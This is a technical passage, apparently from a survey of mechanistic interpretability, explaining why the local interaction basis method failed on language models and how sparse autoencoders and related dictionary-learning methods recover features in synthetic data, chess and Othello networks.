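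For GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues ran PCA on 50,000 sequences of web text (51 million tokens). The Jacobians took much more compute, so even with the shortcut of random signs, the 24 GPU-hours covered only 500 sequences (512,000 tokens). Without the shortcut, the compute needed would have grown with the square of the sequence length. They drew one set of signs per sequence because, for a fixed amount of compute, adding new data is always better than drawing more signs for the same data. For TinyStories-1M, they computed Jacobians on 10 million tokens, about 20 times as many as for GPT-2 small.

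The first four LIB directions in GPT-2 small mainly encoded a token's position in the text, which explained around 97% of their variance. One direction marked the first token, one rose steadily along the sequence, and two rose and fell in waves. PCA gave very similar results.

The other directions were mostly hard to interpret. Direction 105 in the sixth block responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Tupperware", but also to examples that did not fit this pattern. Direction 109's highest activations were mainly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, along with surnames beginning with H, and its lowest were on tokens like "cos". Neither pattern explained the inputs in between. The team also picked three directions at random. Two had no clear interpretation, and the third had a theme, watching, only at its negative end. Even the partial patterns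 may be misleading, since the strongest examples for a random direction can also look coherent. Overall, LIB's directions were about as interpretable as PCA's.

The interaction graph made sense where position was involved. For example, the directions for position had strong edges to most outputs of the attention layer, as expected, since attention often depends on where a token is. The other edges across attention and MLP layers were dense, and the team could not make much sense of them. They found no evidence of modules.

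Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the edges in GPT-2 small in both bases, but only by letting the model's loss rise by up to 0.1. A rise of 0.1 lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 10% on average (a geometric average). They call this increase relatively large and use it only as an arbitrary threshold for comparing the bases. The remaining graph is still very large, with roughly 29,000 to 118,000 of the about 590,000 possible edges between two layers of 768 directions.

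In GPT-2 small, LIB needed slightly fewer edges than PCA in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. In their summary for Apollo Research's website, Bushnaq and colleagues describe the gain for this model as nonexistent. In TinyStories-1M, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. But the researchers write that a similar gain on GPT-2 small, such as removing 90% of edges instead of 80%, would still be too small for the detailed analysis they wanted.

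### Why did LIB fail on language models?

Bushnaq and colleagues found a dense graph whose nodes were hard to interpret, and they suspect that superposition is the cause. Each direction in a basis would then mix many features and connect to everything those features connect to, which would produce such a graph. But a badly chosen basis would produce the same result even if a good one existed. They present their explanation as speculation, and none of their experiments varies the amount of superposition while keeping everything else fixed.

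The modular addition results suggest that superposition does not fully explain LIB's weak results. Those networks use a limited number of frequencies, and the team expected at most two pure directions for each. The residual stream has 128 dimensions, which should be more than enough for a basis that separates the frequencies, yet LIB was no better than PCA at finding one.

The second rotation is one possible cause. The SVD always gives the sparsest interactions for a single input, but Bushnaq and colleagues call it a guess for the stacked Jacobians of a whole dataset, where they have not proved that it always does so.

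A small example shows how it can go wrong without any superposition. Suppose a layer of width two holds two independent features, a and b, each with variance 1 and positive half the time, and the next layer computes ReLU(a) and ReLU(b). The best basis obviously has one direction for a and one for b, with two edges in total. The gradient of ReLU(a) with respect to a is 1 when a is positive and 0 otherwise, and the same goes for b. The averaged Jacobian table is therefore

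M = [½, 0; 0, ½],

which treats all directions equally. A basis rotated by 45 degrees fits it just as well, although each of its directions affects both outputs, which makes four edges. Exact ties like this are unlikely in a trained network. But when two singular values are close, a little noise in the data can rotate their directions a long way. A direction whose effect is much larger than all others does not have this problem, which may be part of the reason why LIB isolated the distinction between animals and vehicles so well.

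Noise is a bigger concern when data are scarce, and 512,000 tokens is a small dataset for a language model. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would appear about five times. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that LIB may have done better on TinyStories-1M because of the larger dataset, though the smaller model could also be the reason. They did not repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data because even the improvement in TinyStories-1M would not have met their goal. At the same rate, 10 million tokens would have taken about 470 GPU-hours. More data might have helped, but the larger dataset did not reveal modules in TinyStories-1M, so scarce data is unlikely to be the main explanation.

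Commenting on the forum post in which Bushnaq and colleagues announced the results, a reader raised another possible explanation, wondering whether LIB had missed connections that only a large change would reveal. Attention uses the softmax function to turn scores into weights that add up to one. When one score is far above the rest, its weight is almost exactly one, and small changes to the scores hardly affect the weights. Someone replied that averaging gradients along a whole path from a baseline had given qualitatively similar results, which counts against this explanation.

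The same discussion raised a tension between superposition and the prediction behind Bushnaq and colleagues' theory, that training favours few effective parameters. A commenter noted that the two are logically compatible, because the weights could use fewer directions than are available while the activations need more. The commenter added that this would seem to require a quite special, and possibly fragile, relationship with the data. Nobody offered a measurement, so the question remains open.

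A more radical possibility is that no single set of directions, even an overcomplete one, suits the whole layer. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives a hypothetical example in which a language model represents a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional part of a layer, where the dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits (connected parts that perform a task together) look up facts about elphants and read the "elephant" direction. Others work out whether an animal might trouble people with allergies and read the "furriness" direction. The elephant circuit has about fifty connections if we describe the layer by attributes, while the furriness circuit has about a thousand if we describe it by animals.

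Listing all 1,050 directions together does not help. The animal terms already add up to the whole activation, as do the attribute terms, so including both counts everything twice. Halving all the values would correct the total, but they would no longer match the quantities the circuits use, and each circuit would connect to both sets.

A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units, because in this example the model cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq replied that some circuits would still specifically use the elephant direction, and that these would be very hard to recognise in a graph made of attributes. He guesses that such cases are common in language models but has not measured this. The example includes superposition, with a thousand animals in fifty dimensions, so it adds to the original diagnosis instead of replacing it. If he is right, a version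 of LIB with more directions would also have problems.

Superposition remains a plausible main cause in language models because other evidence supports it, but the LIB experiments alone cannot distinguish superposition from a poor choice of rotation.

### What became of the method

Researchers have done little direct follow-up on LIB, but they kept its central idea, that dividing up a network's activations requires knowing how the network uses them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research in January 2025, illustrates this with ten ReLU neurons that together approximate x². Only one combination of the neurons matters to the next layer, and PCA of the activations is unlikely to find it. A commenter pointed out that PCA of the gradients would find it, because every gradient in this example is a multiple of the right direction.

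The post then considers a layer of 40,000 neurons that performs 80,000 such calculations. Each calculation might have one useful direction, which makes twice as many directions as any basis can hold, so using gradients would not be enough to make a method like LIB work. The post lists combined activation and gradient PCA among the techniques that use more of the network's structure, but expresses doubt that any public technique, in its basic form, could handle all of its examples.

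Bushnaq and colleagues had already proposed extending LIB to overcomplete sets of directions. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does something similar, using sparse autoencoders to find the directions while also making the Jacobian between them sparse. Several of LIB's developers instead turned to decomposing the weights. AXRP's *41* (2025), a podcast interview, credits five people with an early method for doing this, four of whom had worked on LIB.

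## How does dictionary learning find more units than a layer has dimensions?

Dictionary learning describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, the dictionary. When a layer has more features than dimensions, the method can still give every feature its own direction by using an overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than the layer has dimensions. LIB cannot do this. An overcomplete dictionary allows infinitely many ways to write the same activation, so dictionary learning favors sums with few terms. The usual tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns the dictionary and computes how much of each direction an activation contains.

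### From images to language models

The idea has roots in neuroscience and signal processing, as Barez and colleagues recount. Neuroscientists proposed that brains represent information with only a few signals active at a time. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary in which natural images are sums of a few elements, and the elements resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Signal processing researchers meanwhile worked out how to write a signal with as few elements as possible from a given dictionary, and later how to learn the dictionary too. In 2021 Yun and colleagues factorised the activations of the language model BERT in a similar way, and in 2023 two groups, led by Cunningham and by Bricken, trained SAEs on language models.

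The classical method, sparse coding, looks for a dictionary D and a code z for each activation h that minimise

Σ ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Each column of the dictionary D is a direction, and each entry of the code z is the amount of the corresponding direction in the reconstruction. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the L1 norm of the code, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Sparse coding alternates between finding the best code for each activation with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed.

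Researchers want a small L0, the number of nonzero entries in the code. But L0 stays the same when a nonzero entry changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The L1 norm is a substitute with a useful gradient.

### Why sparsity picks out particular directions

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains why a method needs something like this penalty. If a code can use every direction on every input, one can rotate the directions and still reconstruct the activations equally well, so no direction means anything in particular. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and only one is active at a time, at strength 1. The codes are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with an L1 norm of 1. After a 45-degree rotation they become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each with an L1 norm of 1.41. Both sets of directions give the same squared error,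 but the penalty is lower for the original set.

Even with sparsity, the order of the directions is arbitrary, and no method of this kind can separate two features that always occur together, as Zhao notes.

Sparsity also makes it possible to recover more features than there are dimensions. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a standard result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most K of N features are active, a width of roughly K log(N/K), times a constant, is enough to recover them. For 50 active features out of 50,000, this is about 345 before the constant, and GPT-2 small has a residual stream of width 768. Reading every feature with one fixed linear map requires a much larger width, which according to Shi and colleagues has to grow nearly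 as fast as K², or 2,500 in this example. The compressed sensing result also assumes a known dictionary whose directions are suitably spread out. Random directions usually are, but one would have to check this for any trained network.

### The sparse autoencoder

Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, which is slow for the millions or billions of activations that researchers collect from a language model. An SAE instead learns a fast formula for the codes. It has two parts:

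z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), then ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder, on the left, multiplies the activation h by a table of weights, adds an offset for each latent and applies a ReLU. The result z has one entry, or latent, for each direction in the dictionary. The decoder adds up the columns of W_dec, which are the dictionary's directions, in the amounts given by z, plus a fixed offset, to give the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the average of

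‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

For GPT-2 small, O'Neill and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,896 latents, 22 times the layer's width. On average, about 36 of them were active at once.

Training usually keeps each column of W_dec at length 1. Otherwise, it could halve every latent and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser.

The language model's weights stay fixed during training. Each training step runs the model on a batch of text and records the activation at one chosen place for each token. The encoder computes a code for each activation, the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code, and the training program averages the loss over the batch. The program then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the SAE's weights and offsets, moves each slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and rescales the decoder's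 columns to length 1. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen3, a family of language models, using batches of 20,480 tokens and phasing in the sparsity penalty over the first 2,000 steps. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents with a target L0 of 80 or 160, so at the lower target a token activates about 0.5% of the smaller dictionary.

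### How a latent gets its label

Training doesn't name the directions it produces, so researchers name each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They usually have a language model do this because there are so many latents. O'Neill and colleagues sampled 500 latents from each of their dictionaries and found the ten tokens, out of 13.1 million, on which each latent was most active. They also multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to score possible next tokens, to estimate which tokens the direction makes more or less likely. GPT-4o then used both lists to write a short explanation of each latent.

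O'Neill and colleagues checked the explanation by giving it to a second copy of GPT-4o with new examples, at least five that activated the latent and five that did not, and asking it to predict which were which. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of "active" predictions that were right with the share of active examples that the model found. The median for their ordinary SAE was about 0.6, which is lower than the 0.67 that answering "active" every time would score with equal numbers of active and inactive examples.

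A good score can also mislead, because the explanation comes from the strongest activations. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that a latent may respond to other things when weakly active. The strongest examples for a random direction often look coherent too, so a plausible label does not show that the network uses the direction.

### What a fast encoder misses

The earlier example with three features in a layer of width two shows the limits of a one-step encoder. Suppose the SAE has learned exactly the right dictionary,

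w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

and its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the code is (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns the activation exactly.

If the first two features are both active at strength 1, interference halves both values and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder turns this into (0.25, 0.43), half of the true activation. The code (1, 1, 0) would reconstruct the activation exactly. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every entry gives other exact codes, such as (1.5, 1.5, 0.5). If the entries cannot be negative, (1, 1, 0) has the smallest L1 norm of all the exact codes, so sparse coding finds it, apart from a small error due to the penalty. If negative entries were allowed, (0, 0, −1) would also be exact and would use only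 one direction.

Different encoder weights would not solve the problem. The first latent should equal 1 when its feature is active alone, with the second feature, or with the third. The activations in these cases are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), which do not lie on one line. Before the ReLU, the latent is a linear function of the activation plus an offset. If such a function in a plane equals 1 at these three points, it equals 1 everywhere, so the latent would be on for every input.

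O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that an encoder with one linear map and one nonlinear function cannot recover every sparse code if two or more features can be active at once and the layer is narrower than the number of features. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also treats an SAE as a fast approximation to sparse coding, in which one pass through the encoder replaces the search for the best code. The theorem does not establish how large the gap is in practice, and an encoder may still do well on the combinations of features that actually occur.

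Sparse coding outperformed an SAE in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments with synthetic data, where 16 features shared 8 dimensions and three were active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the codes from sparse coding correlated more than 10% better with the true codes than the SAE's did. Its dictionary was also about 10% better, so a weak encoder can affect which directions training finds. Giving the SAE's encoder a hidden layer improved the dictionary by a similar amount but the codes only slightly.

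O'Neill and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small are harder to interpret. The SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder had a median labelling score of 0.83, far above the ordinary SAE's 0.6. But sparse coding, which should have the smallest gap, scored no better than the ordinary SAE. They think their implementation of sparse coding was poorly tuned. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which methods could do better at full scale, with tens of millions of latents.

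There is also an argument for keeping the encoder simple. The next layer has to process its input with operations much like the encoder's, a linear map and a nonlinear function, so a more powerful encoder could extract information that the network itself cannot use. Shi and colleagues trace this argument to Bricken's group and note that a later paper repeating it left the test to future work. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a one-step encoder is too restrictive because many rounds of computation produced the activations. But neither how the activations were produced nor a better labelling score shows that later layers can use the information a more powerful encoder extracts.

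### Shrinkage and the variants that avoid it

The L1 penalty causes another error, which occurs even when only one feature is active. Suppose the feature's true strength is 1 and the latent's value is z. The loss is

(1 − z)² + λz.

For a feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz has derivative −2(1 − z) + λ, which is zero at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best value is 0.9 instead of 1, because the change adds 0.01 to the squared error and takes 0.02 off the penalty. Researchers call this shrinkage. It makes strong features look slightly weaker, and at this λ a feature with a strength of 0.1 or less disappears. Sparse coding with an L1 penalty has the same problem, and would return (0.8, 0.8, 0) in the example with two active features.

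In a ReLU encoder, one number also determines both whether a latent is active and how active it is. For example, an offset of −0.3 removes values below 0.3 but also reduces 0.9 to 0.6. JumpReLU SAEs avoid this by learning a threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it are unchanged, so 0.9 stays 0.9. These SAEs also avoid the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty, because they penalise L0 directly instead. Since the threshold's true gradient is zero almost everywhere, training uses an approximate gradient for values near the threshold.

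Gated SAEs use separate calculations to decide whether a latent is active and how large it is, and apply the penalty only to the first. Shi and colleagues report that in many places in a network, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for the same accuracy. Most of the gain came from learning better directions, and only a small part came from removing shrinkage. Human raters who did not know which kind of SAE a latent came from found latents from both kinds about equally interpretable.

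TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. They keep the k largest values for each token and set the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. But every token then gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated it is. BatchTopK SAEs let this number vary by choosing the largest values across a whole batch. Suppose k is 2 and the encoder's values are (1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1) for one token and (0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0) for another. TopK keeps 1.0 and 0.9 for the first token and 0.8 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which gives the first token three latents and the second token one. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold instead, so that a token's code does not depend on the other tokens in the batch.

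Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU SAEs gave the most accurate reconstructions for a given L0 but needed the most tuning, while TopK is practical when compute is limited. They also caution that better reconstruction for a given L0 does not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks. (Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes, address a different problem, the tendency of specific latents to replace general ones.)

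In all of these variants, the squared error gives more weight to directions with more variance, whether or not later layers use them. LIB was designed to avoid this weakness. Shi and colleagues describe a variant by Braun and colleagues that inserts the reconstruction into the network and trains the SAE to preserve the network's output, optionally along with its later activations. In one case, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents in a cluster around a single high-variance direction, while the variant that also preserved later activations had two. Overwriting the direction with values from other inputs barely changed the network's output after the first token, so most of the 593 latents described something the network hardly used.

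### Dead latents

Some latents "die" during training, meaning they stop activating and never recover, because the ReLU cuts off their gradient. If a latent's value before the ReLU is negative, small changes to its encoder weights don't affect the loss, so that input gives them no gradient. If the value is negative on every input, the encoder weights get no gradient at all. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50% of a poorly tuned SAE's latents can be dead. Common causes are bad starting weights and a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training.

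Phasing in the penalty reduces the number of dead latents, as does resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new directions. Bricken's group chose the new directions using inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. O'Neill and colleagues assigned random directions every 15,000 steps, and 11% of their ordinary SAE's latents were still dead at the end of training.

For TopK SAEs, Gao and colleagues added a second loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. They also started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to its own direction. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents died in large dictionaries without such measures, compared with 7% (still more than a million) in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. A latent can also look dead because its feature is rare. If the cutoff is activity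 on 0.01% of tokens, a latent for something that occurs once in 100,000 tokens counts as dead. Keeping latents active makes fuller use of the dictionary but doesn't show that they match the network's features.

### Other constraints

Many other methods also represent activations as combinations of directions, and they differ mainly in their constraints on the directions and coefficients. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) compares several methods by these constraints.

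| Method | Directions | Coefficients | Can be overcomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular | Uncorrelated | No |
| Independent component analysis | Perpendicular after whitening | As independent as possible | Not in its standard form |
| k-means | Unrestricted | One equals 1, the rest are 0 | Yes |
| Nonnegative matrix factorisation | No negative entries | Not negative | Yes |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | Unrestricted | Not negative | Yes |
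| Sparse autoencoder | Usually length 1 | Few nonzero, from a fast encoder | Yes |

Like LIB, independent component analysis (ICA) starts by whitening the activations. LIB then chooses a rotation based on the Jacobian, whereas ICA chooses the rotation that makes the coefficients as far from Gaussian (a bell curve) as possible. Sparse features are strongly non-Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of this, is 0 for a Gaussian but about 95 for a feature that equals 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Mixtures of many independent features are closer to Gaussian, so a strongly non-Gaussian direction is a good candidate for a single feature. If the activations are mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian features, and there are no more features than dimensions, ICA provably recovers the features.

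Cunningham's group found ICA no more interpretable than SAEs. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, attribute such results partly to software that works badly on language models. With a standard stopping rule, their ICA program produced an acceptable fit for only 2 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. When they rescaled every activation to length 1 and accepted a fit once 95% of the components had settled, the program succeeded on 10 layers.

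Expert annotators then examined 150 random components from GPT-2 small and two models with about 2 billion parameters each. They wrote prompts that should activate a component and similar ones that should not. One component scored −22.4 on the word "after" but only −1.0 on "when" in its place in the same sentence. (The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary.) The annotators found a usable label for 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127. They labelled only the side of each component with the strongest response and could revise a label until it fit, so these figures are not comparable with the automated scores for SAEs. SAEBench, a set of standard tests, compares the methods more directly. On it, ICA was competitive with public SAEs at detecting concepts with a few components. ICA was better than the SAEs at changing how the model handled one concept without affecting others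 when the number of edited components was small to medium.

These results show that a basis can capture a good deal of interpretable structure, even though the bases found by LIB and PCA in GPT-2 small did not. They do not show that all of the features fit into a basis, since ICA would miss or mix any features beyond the layer's width. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first look that takes little compute and complements SAEs.

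Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation lets directions have entries of either sign but requires their coefficients to be nonnegative. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to the neurons of MLP layers, so each direction describes a group of neurons that act together. The algorithm alternates between solving for the directions exactly and updating the coefficients by multiplication, which keeps them nonnegative. This constraint does not itself make the coefficients sparse, so *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* adds an L1 penalty, which turns the method into sparse coding with nonnegative codes. Barez and colleagues cite work by Shafran and colleagues in which such features were competitive with those of SAEs in small evaluations, but large comparisons are scarce.

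Some features may also need more than a single direction. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Replacing the activation within that plane changed a model's answers to simple calendar questions, although researchers dispute whether the circle is one feature or several correlated ones. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the activation space into subspaces of several dimensions each, chosen so that activations lie close to their nearest neighbours within each subspace. The resulting subspaces were mostly interpretable and depended less on one another, but the division was still too coarse, so one subspace can contain several features.

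## Does dictionary learning recover known units in small models?

Dictionary learning can recover known units almost perfectly from simple synthetic data, but it does worse when features are crowded, correlated or rare. In networks trained on board games, SAEs capture much of the information about the board, though often not with one latent per piece. Nobody has a list of the true features for language models or image classifiers, so researchers have mostly studied whether latents in these models are easier to interpret than neurons. In small models, they usually are.

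### Planted features

In a synthetic test, researchers choose the feature directions, generate activations from them and check whether an SAE finds the same directions. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran an early version in 2022. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about five of them, each scaled by a random strength between 0 and 1. Some directions were used more often than others. They trained an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty on these activations.

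They scored the dictionary with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If all directions have length 1, it is simply their dot product. For G true directions f_g and learned directions d_j, the score is

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j (d_j · f_g),

the average similarity between each true direction and its closest match in the dictionary. With the right settings the score was close to 1. This slightly surprised the team, since an SAE could in principle reconstruct the data well using other directions. The L1 penalty had to be neither too weak nor too strong, but the acceptable range was almost tenfold. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as there were features recovered nearly all of them.

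Researchers don't know the right settings for a real network in advance. They can look for them by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, because two dictionaries that have both found the true directions should agree. On the synthetic data, agreement peaked at the correct size. When the team tried this on a language model with 31 million parameters, the average similarity between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. They suspected noisy or insufficient data, but agreement would also be low if the model had no such features. Success on planted features shows that SAEs can work if the superposition hypothesis is true, but not that the hypothesis is true.

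### Harder synthetic data

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses planted features that are more like those researchers expect in language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and on average 34 features are active at once. Some features tend to occur together. Most belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "oak" can be active only if "tree" is. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because a large language model probably also has more features than any dictionary trained on it.

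None of the five kinds of SAE tested recovered the features perfectly. Each latent's F1 score measures how well it detects the feature closest to its direction. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. This comparison favors the SAEs, because their score is an average over latents and a feature that no latent matches does not lower it.

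When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced sparsity by raising the number of active latents from 15 to 45, the latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but activated more often when those features were absent.

Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1. F1 can fall because an L1 penalty favors combining features that are active together. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1. With a latent for each, the code is (1, 1) and its L1 norm is 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them would reconstruct the activation equally well with a value of 1.41, which reduces both the L1 penalty and the number of active latents. If the features often occur together, training may therefore produce a latent for the pair. Mixing is more likely when the dictionary has too few latents, because one mixed latent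 can reduce the error for several features.

However, SAEs can fail even when the dictionary has the right size. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. On average 20 features were active, and they set the SAEs to use 20 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (The best match among 3,200 random directions would be about 0.35.)

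When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK SAEs recovered 3 of the 3,200. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its fixed limit on every input allows fewer alternative solutions. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features. Yet all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so the difference in recovery did not show up in reconstruction quality.

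The uneven frequencies help explain how an SAE can reconstruct so much while missing so many features. In this dataset, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. A low recovery rate here mainly means the SAE misses rare features.

The three tests also differ in how crowded the layer is, which we can judge by comparing the layer's width with the compressed sensing estimate, K log(N/K), ignoring its constant factor.

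| Test | Features (N) | Active (K) | K log(N/K) | Width | Latents | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | 512 | 5 | 23 | 256 | 512 to 4,096 | Nearly all features |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 768 | 4,096 | F1 of 0.88 at best |
| Korznikov and colleagues, uneven frequencies | 3,200 | 20 | 102 | 100 | 3,200 | 7 to 43% of features |

The 2022 data had about eleven times the width in this formula, while the data with the lowest recovery had about the formula's width. Failures in such a crowded layer may not carry over to one with more room, and nobody knows how crowded the layers of a real language model are. Crowding doesn't fully explain the failures, though, because TopK found nearly every direction in the same 100 dimensions when the features were equally common.

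Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that features are directions. Their experiment shows that SAEs make mistakes even when this hypothesis is true by construction, but in a real model the hypothesis could also be wrong.

Their results also complicate the case for more powerful encoders. A matching pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, choosing the direction that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained, which avoids some limits of a one-step encoder. It gave the best reconstructions of the five kinds of SAE, but it was poor at recovering the features' directions and at detecting the features. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its recovery of the features got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data.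 O'Neill and colleagues had found that sparse coding beat an ordinary SAE on much smaller synthetic data, so the value of a stronger encoder seems to depend on the algorithm and the data.

Researchers can also use planted features to test the scores they apply to SAEs trained on language models, where the true features are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained SAEs with an "oracle" that is given the exact directions and strengths of 4,096 of the features in SynthSAEBench. Shi and colleagues report that the oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on one standard score, which measures how well deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. A high score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

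### Chess and Othello

Networks trained on board games learn their own internal representations, but researchers know the exact board position after every move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two transformers, each with eight layers and a width of 512. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Both networks receive only lists of moves, but linear probes can read the position of nearly every piece from their activations.

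This gives a list of properties that an SAE might find, such as "there is a white knight on f3". The list has 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

Coverage measures whether each property has its own latent. For every property, the researchers take the F1 score of the latent that detects it best, then average these scores. Board reconstruction can use several latents to detect one property. The researchers collect the latents that detect the property with at least 95% precision and mark it as present whenever any of them is active. They then calculate an F1 score for the resulting board.

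Suppose four latents each respond to a different quarter of the positions with a white knight on f3, and to nothing else. Each has perfect precision but only 25% recall, so its F1 is 0.4, and coverage for this property is also 0.4. Together they respond to every case, so board reconstruction is perfect.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
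|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The SAEs captured much of the board but usually did not give each piece on each square its own latent. The low scores for untrained networks show that the results depend on what the networks learned. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents did better on these measures than those with 4,096, although they looked equally good on the usual reconstruction and sparsity measures.

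Board reconstruction scores can be misleading because many chess pieces stay on their starting squares. Shi and colleagues describe a check at layer 1 of the chess network, where probes found little information about the board. The SAE's reconstruction score there was still 0.52, but it fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares.

Coverage may be low because board positions are not very sparse. Late in an Othello game most squares are full, so a code with one latent per disc would need dozens of active latents. A sparsity penalty instead favours latents for common groups of discs, as in the example with two correlated features. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that latents in an Othello network were active far more often than in language models. In the late MLP layers, the average number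 of active latents came close to the network's width of 128. If this explanation is right, SAEs may do better on language than on Othello.

Single squares may also be the wrong units to test against. A network that only has to predict legal moves could use units such as "this move would flip a disc to the left". However, the directions for single squares do affect the network's predictions. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) describes earlier work in which Nanda and colleagues changed an Othello network's activations along directions found by probes, and its predicted moves changed to match.

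Some early attempts did much worse. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues, whose SAE found only 9 of 180 board properties that probes could find. Later work raised the number to 33 by using separate weights for the encoder and decoder and looking at earlier layers. All nine original latents detected whether a square was empty, which a network can work out from the list of moves without tracking flips.

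Zhang started with latents and looked for rules that describe them, rather than starting with properties. He trained a six-layer transformer on 6×6 Othello, then SAEs with 8,192 latents, 64 times the network's width. Replacing activations with the SAEs' reconstructions barely affected the network's ability to predict legal moves. For each latent, he fitted a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board and the earlier moves.

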